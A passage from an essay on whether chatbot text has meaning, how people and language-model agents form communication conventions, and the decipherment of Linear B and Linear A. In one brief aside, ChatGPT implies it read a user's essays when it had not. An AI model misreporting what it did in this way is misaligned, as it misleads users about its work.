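As a toy example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (0.5, 0.5), "cave" is (1, 0) and "cricket" (the game) is (0, 1). Suppose also that attention replaces the vector for "bat" with the average of that vector and an earlier word's vector.

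| Earlier word | Vector for "bat" before attention | Vector for "bat" after attention |
|---|---|---|
| cave | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| cricket | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |

A real model uses far longer vectors, learns how much weight to give each earlier word, and repeats the process through many layers. Its later layers can have clearly different vectors for the two uses of "bat". Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an earlier transformer, as evidence that such vectors encode the different senses of a word.

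So this reason for denying that LLMs have implicit intentions fails as it stands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same mistake when they object that an LLM would have a single vector for "Muhammad", and so might refer to the famous boxer when telling another Muhammad his credit score. An LLM's vector for the name can differ between a conversation about boxing and one about credit.

The point about tokens is also weaker than it looks, because listeners have to find the words in speech too. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it", for example, can sound the same. Stone and Stojnić note that human learners and computer models seem to use similar statistical evidence to find words.

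Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that the two different vectors might only reflect the fact that "bat" occurs among two groups of words, without representing animals or sports equipment. The vectors count against their argument only if something connects an LLM's internal states with the world. If deference or training provides that connection, their argument loses much of its support.

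### Meaning as useful pretence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from chatbot outputs if those outputs are meaningless. They adapt an example from Putnam in which an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". On their account, anyone who reads the trail is pretending that a competent English speaker produced it. They call the result ersatz meaning.

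Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On this account, no fact makes "bat" in the reply refer to the animal. The user should interpret it that way anyway, because that interpretation makes the reply relevant and will probably teach her something true.

This explains how the user arrives at an interpretation, but not why acting on it usually works. A person who followed directions left by ants would soon be lost. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot's output, unlike the ant's trail, depends on what people have written about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that this makes chatbots reliable and still deny that it gives their outputs meaning. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, but they don't think an LLM preserves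 meaning in this way.

They support this by imagining a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. An LLM trained on its texts would end up with the same internal numbers, so they conclude that LLMs are sensitive only to patterns in text. The example shows that the numbers alone don't determine what the outputs mean, but the outputs could still have a meaning that depends on which community produced the texts. A photocopier would also make identical copies for both communities, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think those copies can be meaningful.

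### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbot text is meaningful but reject the second claim, that meaningful text requires communicative intentions. They think this claim is false even for people, and they rely on psychological findings about how people produce speech.

When someone wants to mention a tennis racket, the concept activates the word "racket" in her mental lexicon, the store of words she knows. Activation spreads to related words, including "bat". Normally "racket" is the most active, so her speech system selects it, works out its sounds and sends instructions to her mouth. Occasionally "bat" is the most active, and she unintentionally says "tennis bat" instead of the "racket" she intended.

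Words said by a slip of the tongue keep their ordinary meanings. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". What she has said is false, because "rats" still means rats, and she loses the point even if everyone can tell that it was a slip. Mrs Malaprop's case is different because she intends her hearers to take "epitaphs" in a certain way, while the contestant doesn't intend to say "rats" at all.

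The quiz example is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On their definition, a speaker's implicit intention depends on which thought explains what she says. A thought about cats made the contestant say "rats", so by that definition she intended to communicate something true about cats. They would need to add that convention determines what "rats" means despite this intention. But then a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker doesn't intend to use it with that meaning.

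However, slips don't prove as much as Stone and Stojnić need. The contestant did have communicative intentions, since she was trying to tell the quizmaster something in English and made a mistake. Her slip shows that a speaker doesn't need a separate, successful intention for every word, but it doesn't show that something with no intentions at all can use words. Showing that requires a positive account of what makes a sound or a mark a word.

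### Why a chatbot's marks differ from the waves'

On Stone and Stojnić's account, an utterance is a use of a particular word if a process of selection picked out an item that then shaped the utterance, and that item has the right causal history. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means a loud noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a noise. An utterance is a use of the tennis word if the item the speaker selected is connected, through the people she learned it from, to the Arabic origin.

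This also changes the treatment of Napoleon the aardvark. Kripke thinks the owner gives an old name a new reference, while Stone and Stojnić think the owner has coined a new name with the same spelling. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second.

An LLM gets its words in a roughly similar way. During training, some occurrences of "racket" appear near "tennis" and "serve", and others near "din" and "banging". The model predicts better if it gives these two groups different vectors, so training gradually separates them. When the model later writes "racket", one of these patterns helps produce the word, and the pattern comes from texts in which people used the same word.

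The waves' marks meet neither condition. Waves have no store of words to select from, and earlier uses of "slumber" and "spirit" did not affect the shapes in the sand. If English speakers had always called Madrid "Toledo", a chatbot trained on their texts would write that Toledo is the capital of Spain, but the waves would leave the same marks.

Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves in chess although the program isn't deliberately following the rules. They don't claim that chatbots take part in conventions as Lewis understood them, or that a chatbot means what it writes. The chatbot's sentence about Madrid is true in English, but whether the chatbot has told anyone anything is a separate question.

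Their account can also explain the bat in the window. When Sita mistakes the baseball bat for an animal, her belief about an animal leads her to select the animal word, so her sentence is false. The account gives the result Hattiangadi and Schoubye wanted without requiring an intention in addition to the selection.

### Pronouns and new names

Much of what a sentence says depends on its context as well as on the choice of words. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language determine most of what philosophers have attributed to intentions. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", for example, "him" refers to Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if the two halves describe parallel events.

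They think the parallel reading follows a rule of English, because readers can't easily override it. In the linguist Andrew Kehler's example, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", "her" could sensibly refer to Thatcher. But readers find the sentence odd and tend to think the writer has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If readers were simply looking for the most plausible intention, they should have no trouble taking "her" to mean Thatcher.

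This is good evidence that intentions don't always determine what a pronoun refers to. It doesn't explain what makes the sentence about Phil and Stanley describe a result rather than a parallel, since English allows both. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two different underlying structures, each with a definite meaning. For a chatbot's sentence to have one of those meanings, something in the process that produced it would have to favour one structure, just as the selection of a word favours one of the words spelled "racket".

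New names also test whether a text needs an intending author to have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. They concluded that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre and that GPT-4 must have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that if a friend wrote such a text while thinking of the politician Paul Barras, whose life she had misremembered, it would still be about Robespierre.

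Many people may feel that the friend has instead said several false things about Barras. Someone can refer to Peano even if their only belief about him is false. But "Peano" was in use before that person formed the belief, whereas "Marion Starlight" has no earlier use, so readers can use only the description to work out who is meant. The example therefore somewhat supports the view that a new name can refer without a matching intention, but it relies on a judgement that not everyone will share.

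### Chatbots as agents

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept the first two claims and reject the third. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which Stone and Stojnić discuss at length, they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has beliefs and desires, makes assertions and answers questions. They start from how people ordinarily make sense of chatbots, which is by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them at once. They think these attributions are reliable enough that philosophers should be slow to reject them, and that theories based on human minds may need to change.

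Attributing a mental state to a chatbot can come naturally and still be a mistake. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn users' sentences into questions. Users felt that they were talking to someone sympathetic. More recently, when she talked with ChatGPT, Guinzburg naturally assumed it was reading her essays, but it wasn't. These examples don't refute Cappelen and Dever, since a person who lied about reading an essay would still have beliefs and intentions. But they show that such attributions need support from what the system does over time or from how it works.

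Stone and Stojnić's main complaint is that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's idea of implicit intention could help provide that explanation. If an intention is an internal state that represents something and leads to a sentence about it, researchers can look for such states in an LLM. The idea was introduced to avoid demanding too much of ordinary speakers, and because it demands less, LLMs may satisfy it more easily than Hattiangadi and Schoubye expected.

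### What the designers intended

Another way to keep the second claim is to locate the intention outside the chatbot. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get automated messages from the same bank. "Message for SAMUEL" refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature can state a truth, because its makers designed it to do so. The essay argues that developers designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and that its sentences are meaningful when the design succeeds.

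The essay compares the poem on the beach with an LLM created by accident, whose random numbers happen to match those of a trained chatbot, and argues that neither would produce truths. This agrees with Stone and Stojnić about the waves but gives a different reason, since the accidental LLM has neither designers nor a history.

The essay is less reliable on how LLMs work. It argues that names don't reach ChatGPT through chains of communication because training uses texts only as data about sequences of words. It supports this partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, but in an exchange included in the essay, ChatGPT's responses attribute these descriptions to published documents in its training data rather than to any knowledge of its inner workings.

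Stone and Stojnić think designers' intentions explain well what the output of older systems means. The engineers who build a program for writing weather forecasts decide which words should express which measurements. Nobody decided that ChatGPT should write "those pieces" to Guinzburg or that the phrase should refer to her essays. The bank example suggests that a general intention might be enough, since it was enough there even though the programmers didn't think about either Samuel. But the bank's system also had a customer record that linked each message to one man. A developer's general wish that a chatbot should write English may explain why "bat" is an English word in its output, but not which of the two English words it is.

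Meaning may not require an aim to produce true answers. If a dishonest landlord designed a thermostat to display 21 degrees however cold the flat was, the display would still mean that the temperature was 21 degrees, and the tenants would complain that this was false.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that researchers can investigate. Suppose an LLM writes "A bat is stuck in the window" after a passage about caves. Researchers could change the internal pattern associated with the animal sense and see whether the next sentence mentions a handle instead of wings. If the next sentence did change in this way, the model's choice of word would involve something like the selection Stone and Stojnić describe. If no internal difference affected what the model wrote next, there would be less reason to think that it had used one word "bat" rather than the other.

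We can also test whether a chatbot behaves as though it has something particular to communicate. A person who wants to tell a visitor that Madrid is the capital of Spain will find another way of saying it if she can't use the word "Madrid", and will try again if the visitor misunderstands. Cappelen and Dever's view would gain support if a chatbot did this reliably, even with users who would prefer a different answer, and would lose support if the chatbot changed its message whenever a different one would please the user more. Stone and Stojnić doubt that newer features such as step-by-step reasoning make a difference, because the same kind of reward model still guides the choice of words. They would find it harder to explain a system that kept to one message even when doing so lowered its reward.

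Other disagreements are mainly about the word "meaning". When a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", Hattiangadi and Schoubye and their opponents can agree that readers interpret the sentence by the conventions of English, that a reader can learn something from it, and that nobody need have intended to say it on this occasion. Stone and Stojnić say that these conventions give the output meaning, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that they give it only ersatz meaning. No experiment on the chatbot will show who is using "meaning" correctly. For sentence meaning, Stone and Stojnić's usage seems better, because it lets us say that a chatbot's claim is false without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

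The choice still affects how we describe mistakes. If a user thinks the chatbot's answer about flying mammals concerns baseball bats, Stone and Stojnić can say that she has misunderstood it, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that she has chosen an unhelpful interpretation.

Suppose the manager had asked a chatbot to write "Delete the old reports with the drafts" and forwarded it without reading it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view makes her like Sita repeating an overheard remark, except that no original speaker's intention could settle what it meant. Cappelen and Dever's view allows that the chatbot may have intended one grouping. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the words have their English meanings, but the sentence has a single reading only if the process that produced it favoured one grouping. Even then, that grouping might not match what the manager wanted done with her files.

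## How people and machines communicate before they share a code

When the students in Irvine developed their codes, they already knew from the instructions which of their choices were signals. Someone who meets a stranger without a shared code must first show that she is communicating at all, since on Grice's account the stranger can't understand her unless he recognises that she intends something by what she does.

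### Movements that double as signals

Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie designed a computer game to study this problem (*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, 2009). Two players, who never meet, each move a stick man around their own box of four squares. The computer randomly colours each square red, blue, green or yellow. Both players see both stick men move, but each sees only the colours in her own box. They score a point if they finish the round on squares of the same colour. At least one colour always appears in both boxes. After the round, the computer reveals all the colours and assigns new ones.

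The game had no separate channel for messages. Players could only move between squares, which they also had to do to reach a colour, and the stick men always travelled from centre to centre, so nobody could trace letters. The experimenters didn't decide who would signal or what a signal would look like. A pair's final score was its longest run of successful rounds, so playing quickly was not enough.

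Players can do fairly well without communicating if both always go to red when they have it. Suppose the computer colours the squares independently and redraws them whenever the boxes have no colour in common. Both boxes will then contain red in about 48% of rounds. In the other rounds the players have to guess, so a long run of successes is unlikely.

Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate, with final scores between 14 and 83. The other five scored between 3 and 7, although they had 40 minutes and everyone in the experiment was fluent in a language. Five of the successful pairs built their codes in roughly the same way, though some didn't reach the last step:

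1. Both players adopt a default colour, often red, and go straight to it whenever they have it.
2. A player who has no red does something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of her box. Players said afterwards that they had meant something like "No red!" or "Not plan A!"
3. Her partner notices and chooses another colour, even though he has red.
4. After some mismatches, both players settle on the same second choice, say blue.
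5. The odd movement comes to mean blue.
6. The players agree on movements for the remaining two colours, which they find easy by this stage.

In the other two successful pairs, one player invented a whole system and kept using it until the other worked it out.

The odd movement stands out because the partner expects a direct trip to red. Before the pair has a default colour, a player who moves back and forth might just be passing the time. Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran the game with another 12 pairs, changing it so that whenever a pair scored on a colour, at least one player lacked that colour in the next round. All the codes from the first version would still have worked, but going to red every time could no longer produce two points in a row. Only two of these 12 pairs succeeded.

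Across both versions, 17 pairs included a player who tried to signal by repeating a movement. The partner understood in all six pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't. Perceptive players may be better both at finding a default colour and at noticing signals, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the difference between the two versions. Together, the two comparisons make a good case that a shared expectation took the place of a code by allowing a departure from it to serve as a message.

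Players also needed feedback, because a player who suggests green doesn't know whether her partner has green until he responds. In the best systems, one player went to red and waited, and a partner without red replied with the sign for another colour. Pairs that started such exchanges earlier tended to score higher.

Other experimenters have made the task easier. In a game Bruno Galantucci published in 2005, players invented signs to coordinate their movements, but they were given a channel for sending them, so they knew that whatever arrived through it was almost certainly a message. Jan Peter de Ruiter and colleagues provided no separate channel but decided in advance which player would be the sender. In both games, a sign could also resemble what it stood for. Scott-Phillips and colleagues had tried to rule out such resemblance in their own game, and they think it is the main reason so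 many more of de Ruiter's pairs succeeded.

### Signals that resemble things

In *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, Cheng, Kuo and colleagues compared signs that resemble things with signs that don't. In each of 13 pairs, a teacher had to convey an instruction such as "Touch all objects that are blue and square" to a student, and the two could communicate only by driving cars around an on-screen map. Teachers usually began by driving into the right objects while the student watched. But if every red object on the map was also a square, this didn't show whether the student should look for red things or squares. Quine described the same problem with pointing at rabbits. One teacher dealt with it by tracing a square with her car.

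Students came to understand 81% of the signs that resembled their meaning, such as the traced square, and 68% of those that worked by contact or closeness, such as driving into an object. They understood only 28% of the arbitrary signs. Teachers kept introducing arbitrary signs, partly because a car can't easily imitate a colour.

Sounds can resemble things too. In *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures* (2021), Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues used recordings of English speakers trying to express 30 meanings, such as "sleep", "tiger" and "that", without words. Listeners from many language backgrounds guessed what each sound meant. In *Exploring the Guessing-Game Experimental Paradigm* (2026), Kuleshova, Ćwiek and colleagues played the same recordings to 200 people but asked them to type their own answers.

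| Experiment | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 25 languages | chose from six written meanings | 64.6% correct (chance: 16.7%) |
| In person, seven groups | pointed to one of 12 pictures | 55.0% correct (chance: 8.3%) |
| Replication, in English | typed any answer | 12.4% at least partly similar to the intended meaning |

The first two results are impressive, although the researchers had picked the three recordings of each meaning that American listeners guessed best. The third suggests that much of the listeners' success came from having a list of answers. A listener who hears a growl and has to choose between "tiger", "knife", "water", "fruit", "one" and "sharp" only needs to realise that the sound comes from an animal. Without the list, the growl could mean a dog, anger or a warning to stay away.

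The replication also scored answers strictly. It counted "drinking" as unrelated to "water", for example, although a computer measure of how closely words are related gave such answers some credit. People often identified the right general meaning but seldom the exact concept. For "sleep", 249 of 603 answers were "snore" or "snoring". These listeners had recognised what the sound imitated but not what its maker meant to convey, as Grice's distinction between a photograph and a drawing would lead us to expect.

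Kuleshova and colleagues found something similar with gestures that chimpanzees and bonobos use. In an earlier study, people had beaten chance when choosing from four possible meanings. When people typed their own answers, most were unrelated to the gesture's meaning, and telling people what had happened just before the gesture didn't help. The researchers point out that neither format is much like ordinary life, where the situation usually limits what someone might mean but nobody supplies a list. The manager's mime falls between the two formats, because her assistant has no list of answers, but the folder on the screen and his job make deletion an obvious candidate.

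Human gestures may also be less novel than they look. Macuch Silva, Holler and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodality and the origin of a novel communication system in face-to-face interaction*, report that 95% of people in one study mimed sleeping by laying their head on joined hands, which is arguably already a convention. They therefore asked pairs to describe unfamiliar images and sounds that have no standard gesture. Gestures still worked better than wordless sounds, and people who could use both were about as accurate as those who used only gestures, but quicker. So resemblance can help people understand each other without conventional gestures, though these participants, unlike the first people to communicate, knew that their partners were trying to tell them something.

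### A language that nobody taught

The experiments last about an hour and produce a handful of signs. Deaf children who have hearing parents and no access to a sign language often go much further by inventing homesign, a system of gestures for communicating with their families. Macuch Silva and colleagues cite research by Susan Goldin-Meadow and others showing that homesign consists mostly of gestures that resemble what they stand for, but that children also develop regular ways of combining them.

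Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new language from the gestures they had used at home. Most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when new schools in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. Meanwhile, the children combined their home gestures and began to sign to each other. No adult taught them to do this or knew the resulting language.

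Children who arrived in the 1980s learned to sign from the older ones and made the language more systematic. The first cohort tended to describe a ball rolling down a hill with a single hand movement that showed both the rolling and the descent, as hearing people often do when they describe the same event. Later cohorts more often made a sign for rolling followed by a sign for going down. They also used locations in space more consistently to show which signs belonged together, such as signs for two actions involving the same person.

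Splitting one movement into two signs makes the signing look less like the event, but it lets a signer combine "roll" with "up" or "down" with "walk". This ability was hard to explain with Lewis's convention of truthfulness. The younger children can't have copied the splitting from the older ones, who did it much less, so it supports the idea that learners contribute some of a language's structure themselves. But they were adding to a system that already had a community of users, which a child with homesign doesn't have. Resemblance and a common life at school let the children start communicating without a code, and the code that developed depended less on resemblance as new children learned it.

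### The naming game

Computer simulations can show whether a population needs anything like human minds to settle on a word. The computer scientist Luc Steels pioneered such simulations in the 1990s, and later researchers simplified them into the minimal naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the rules. Agents begin with no words for an object and meet in random pairs. The speaker uses one of its words, or invents one if it has none. If the hearer already knows the word, both agents forget all their other words for the object. Otherwise, the hearer adds the word to its list.

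Here is one way a game with four agents might go:

| Meeting | Word | Result | What the agents know afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaks to B | "bim" | B learns it | A and B: bim |
| C speaks to D | "tok" | D learns it | C and D: tok |
| B speaks to C | "bim" | C learns it | C: tok, bim |
| A speaks to C | "bim" | success | C: bim |
| C speaks to D | "bim" | D learns it | D: tok, bim |
| B speaks to D | "bim" | success | all four: bim |

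"Tok" could just as easily have won, and no agent knows what the whole group is doing. But the game ensures that agents can recognize a word, and that they know which object it names and whether a meeting has succeeded. Quine's linguist had none of these advantages when she heard "Gavagai".

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the simple agents with LLMs. In their main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. Agents could see their last five meetings, but their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a group. The researchers shuffled the list each time so that agents couldn't use its order to coordinate. The whole group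 came to use one letter with all four models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024. Groups of 200 also came to use one letter.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference between them. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose each about half the time. But after two failed meetings, in which it had played M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would choose Q 85% of the time when the letters in that history were swapped, but it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this pushed the group towards M. So a group can have a preference that testing one agent at a time would not reveal.

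Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing their training data. They described the game to 14 LLMs and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the prompts presented the game as one with a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

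The reply is convincing on the narrower question, because an agent can't work out whether to choose Q or M just from knowing about coordination games. But Barrie and Törnberg are right that these agents start with relevant knowledge. They can follow English instructions and were trained on text about games like this one, so the experiment shows how models that already have a language can add a convention to it.

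A more recent result suggests that agents may sometimes agree without any process of convergence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 study of newer populations, found that for five models, copies of the same model matched in all of their first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Random choices from the ten names would have matched one time in ten. The simple agents of the minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 meetings to agree. The study therefore shows that similar minds can coordinate without a shared code, since copies of one model can make the same choice before they have exchanged anything.

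These letters also don't name anything. Agents earn points only by choosing alike, as callers in Oberlin did by redialling or waiting, so the experiments are about conventions rather than meaning. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) had agents agree on invented words for strange visual objects that have no name in any human language. Groups of up to twenty agents settled on words for up to ten objects. Each agent kept its own memory of words, but all processed the images with CLIP, the model that learned to match pictures with captions. They could therefore rely on classifying the objects in similar ways, whereas Quine thought the linguist had no right to assume this about the people she was studying.

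### Partners who never trained together

A harder test is to pair agents that developed their codes separately, like a sexton from one town and a Revere from another.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) measures this problem. Communication improved performance by 0.288 on the study's scale for agents that had trained together. Across 90 pairings of senders and receivers from different training runs, the average gain was 0.001, and communication reduced performance in 51 of them. When an agent was paired with a copy of itself, the average gain was only about 0.04, because an agent can learn to send signals in one code and understand signals in another. So similar minds are not always enough for communication, although they were enough for the LLMs that all picked the first name on a list.

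Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, looked for conditions under which strangers could communicate successfully at the first attempt. They imagined a robot that signals by moving to a place on a grid, watched by a camera that must infer its goal. Longer journeys use more energy, and the robot needs to express some goals more often than others. Suppose it has three goals, which come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and three signals, which are walks of one, two and three steps. If it uses the shortest walk for the most common goal and the longest for the rarest, it walks 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 steps on average. The other five codes all take more steps, and the next best, which swaps the signals for the two rarer goals, averages 1.7.

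A robot and a camera that have never met can therefore arrive at the same code if each looks for the one that takes the least effort. Their common circumstances make one code stand out, much as salience does in Lewis's account. But this works only if the places take different amounts of effort to reach. If two of them were each two steps away, nothing would determine which one stood for the 30% goal, and separately trained partners would often choose differently. Bullard and colleagues' method compares the codes from several training runs to find signals that are interchangeable in this way, then trains agents not to rely on the difference between them.

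Strangers can also communicate through resemblance. In Kim's *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), one agent sees a picture and draws a few straight lines, and another uses the drawing to pick out a picture of the same kind of thing from ten candidates. The agents trained only within their own groups, but when Kim tested them with agents from other groups, those from larger groups understood the strangers better. An agent with many partners has to draw in a way that works for all of them, so it can't rely on the private habits of a few. The drawings from larger groups also looked more like the pictures, and drawings from different groups became more alike. All the agents used networks of the same general design, however, so we can't tell how well they would understand a stranger that processed images differently.

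### What the first signal meant

The colour game lets us ask what a signal means the first time anyone uses it. A player who has no red may move back and forth until her partner chooses something else. She wants him to give up on red, and the movement gives him no reason to do so unless he recognises that she wants this. Her intentions therefore seem to meet Grice's three clauses. He would say she meant something by the movement even though it had no standing meaning yet, and even if her partner missed what she meant.

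It is less clear whether she meant "No red!", which describes her box, or "Not plan A!", which tells her partner what to do. Players gave both explanations, and the game would be no different if a player had never decided between them. The lantern that might be a report or an order was indeterminate in the same way. Her intention may have been definite about red without being definite about whether she was describing her box or telling her partner what to do.

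Davidson's criterion is whether her partner interpreted the movement as she intended. He can do this without a convention by asking why a sensible person would waste time moving back and forth. We can't tell from the score whether he has succeeded. If she means "no red" and he understands her but chooses green, they may get no point because she has no green. If she means "blue" and he takes her to mean only "no red", he may choose blue by luck, and they score although he misunderstood her. Scott-Phillips and colleagues had more evidence than the score because they also asked the players, and partners' accounts agreed.

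On Lewis's account, the pair has no signalling system until each player reliably associates the movement with blue and expects the other to do so. By then, repetition has made the signal's meaning more specific as well as more secure, since the player who first moved back and forth wasn't recommending blue. Grice and Davidson better explain how the signal could work before there was a convention, but Lewis's account is better at explaining how it came to mean blue, which nobody had in mind at first.

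That order doesn't apply to agents that start with random signals and learn a code, as in the urn model. Their first signals don't express an intention, so any meaning their signals have comes from training. The human experiments therefore don't show that every code must begin with someone meaning something, though human codes may have begun that way even if the simulated ones didn't.

Even in the colour game, repetition doesn't fully settle what a movement means. At first, players use the movement to suggest blue only when they have no red, so it could mean either "blue" or "I have no red, so let's try blue". The difference matters when a player who does have red wants to suggest blue because her partner has just told her that he has no red. If she makes the movement and he goes to blue without concluding that she has no red either, they have started to use it simply for the colour. They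 may never have considered which of the two it meant before that round.

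## Whether meaning can be recovered from text alone

A player in the colour game who did not understand a movement could watch for another one a few seconds later. Someone reading a clay tablet from Bronze Age Crete cannot wait for another message, because everyone who knew the code died more than three thousand years ago.

Two closely related scripts from Crete can help show what a reader can recover from text alone. Scribes used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC, then adapted it to make Linear B. Both scripts have signs for syllables and small pictures for goods, and palace officials kept records in both. Scholars have been able to read Linear B since 1952 but still can't read Linear A.

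### A grid without sounds

The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains that two things about Linear B were fairly clear before anyone could read it. Apart from the pictures, it had 87 signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a vowel, such as "a", or a consonant and a vowel, such as "pa". The pictures of people, animals and goods showed that the tablets were administrative records.

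The American classicist Alice Kober found groups of words that differed only in their last sign. The Italian word for "good", for example, is "buono" in the masculine and "buona" in the feminine. In a syllabic script, these would end in the signs for "no" and "na", which share a consonant. So if two signs alternate at the end of what seems to be the same word, they probably share a consonant, even if nobody knows which one.

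The British architect Michael Ventris took this further. Chadwick (1970), who later worked with him, describes how Ventris used the pictures of men and women to pick out masculine and feminine words. If masculine words usually have the same vowel in their endings, as "dominus" and "servus" do in Latin, the signs that end them share a vowel. By September 1951 he had arranged many of the signs in a grid with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, but he didn't know which consonant or vowel each row or column stood for.

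Ventris could work out a word's meaning without knowing its sound. One sign often appeared at the end of words in lists, and the same words also occurred without it. He concluded that the sign probably meant "and", which Latin can also express with an ending.

He still expected the language to be related to Etruscan, a poorly understood language of ancient Italy. This makes the grid better evidence for what followed, since he can't have arranged it to produce Greek.

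### Two place names

Early in 1952 Ventris guessed that some words in the headings of the Knossos tablets were names of Cretan towns known from later Greek sources. The table shows his reasoning, using the signs' modern numbers.

| Sign | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 08 | a | It often begins words |
| 30 | ni | Comparison with a related script from Cyprus |
| 73 and 12 | mi and so | They make 08-73-30-12 "a-mi-ni-so", or Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos |
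| 52 | no | It is in the same column as "so" and the same row as "ni" |
| 70 | ko | It is in the same column as "so", and makes 70-52-12 "ko-no-so", or Knossos |

The first reason depends on how syllabic scripts work. In the middle of a word, a vowel usually follows a consonant, so one sign covers both. Writers need a sign for a vowel alone mainly at the start of a word.

As Ventris filled in more of the grid, the words began to look like an old form of Greek. In 1953 a newly discovered tablet provided a check. The signs he read as "ti-ri-po-de" appear on it before a picture of a three-legged vessel and the number 2, and the Greek for "two tripods" is "tripode". Ventris hadn't used this tablet to assign sounds to the signs, so the match is hard to explain as a coincidence.

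The decipherment therefore depended on three pieces of outside knowledge: a related script that scholars had deciphered in the nineteenth century, the names of Cretan towns, and Greek itself. The grid made each piece much more useful, because one correct value helped to fix others in its row and column. But without any outside knowledge, the grid would have shown only which signs shared a consonant or vowel, not what those sounds were.

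Knowing the language doesn't make up for having too few examples. In *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Judson reports that nearly one-sixth of the signs still lack a settled sound value, in many cases because they seldom occur. The scribes presumably knew how to pronounce these signs, so the answer exists even though we don't know it.

### Why nobody can read Linear A

Because Linear A and Linear B have about 60 syllable signs in common, scholars can guess the sounds of many Linear A words, but they don't know what most of them mean. Mint's *Cracking the code* points out that Linear A has no text with a translation and no known related language, the two usual starting points for decipherment. Researchers have had more success using computers on Ugaritic, because they knew it was a Semitic language, like Hebrew.

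In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed that Linear A also records a Semitic language, now extinct. He guessed that one word in a series of prayers came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then used programs written with AI to test the idea on other inscriptions, and arrived at values for 40 signs and a list of 408 words. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by an acquaintance of his, says that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. It was still under review in the Mint article, which Stuff South Africa reprinted in September 2026, so Linear A remains undeciphered.

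The length of Di Mino's word list is not strong evidence in itself. Someone who can choose both the sounds of the signs and the Semitic roots to compare them with will find some matches by chance, especially among short words. His sound values would be much more convincing if they made sense of a text he hadn't used to derive them, as Ventris's did with the tripod tablet.

Naked Science's *Лингвист восстановил возможное звучание всех знаков Фестского диска* reports that the linguist Brent Davis proposed experimental sounds for all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disc, an undeciphered clay disc from Crete. He then found 108 of the disc's 115 different pairs of neighbouring syllables in Linear A texts. But when he was unsure of a sign's sound, he preferred the one that produced more matches, so the total partly reflects his own choices. Even if the disc and Linear A record the same language, that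 would not show what either means.

### Matching words by their company

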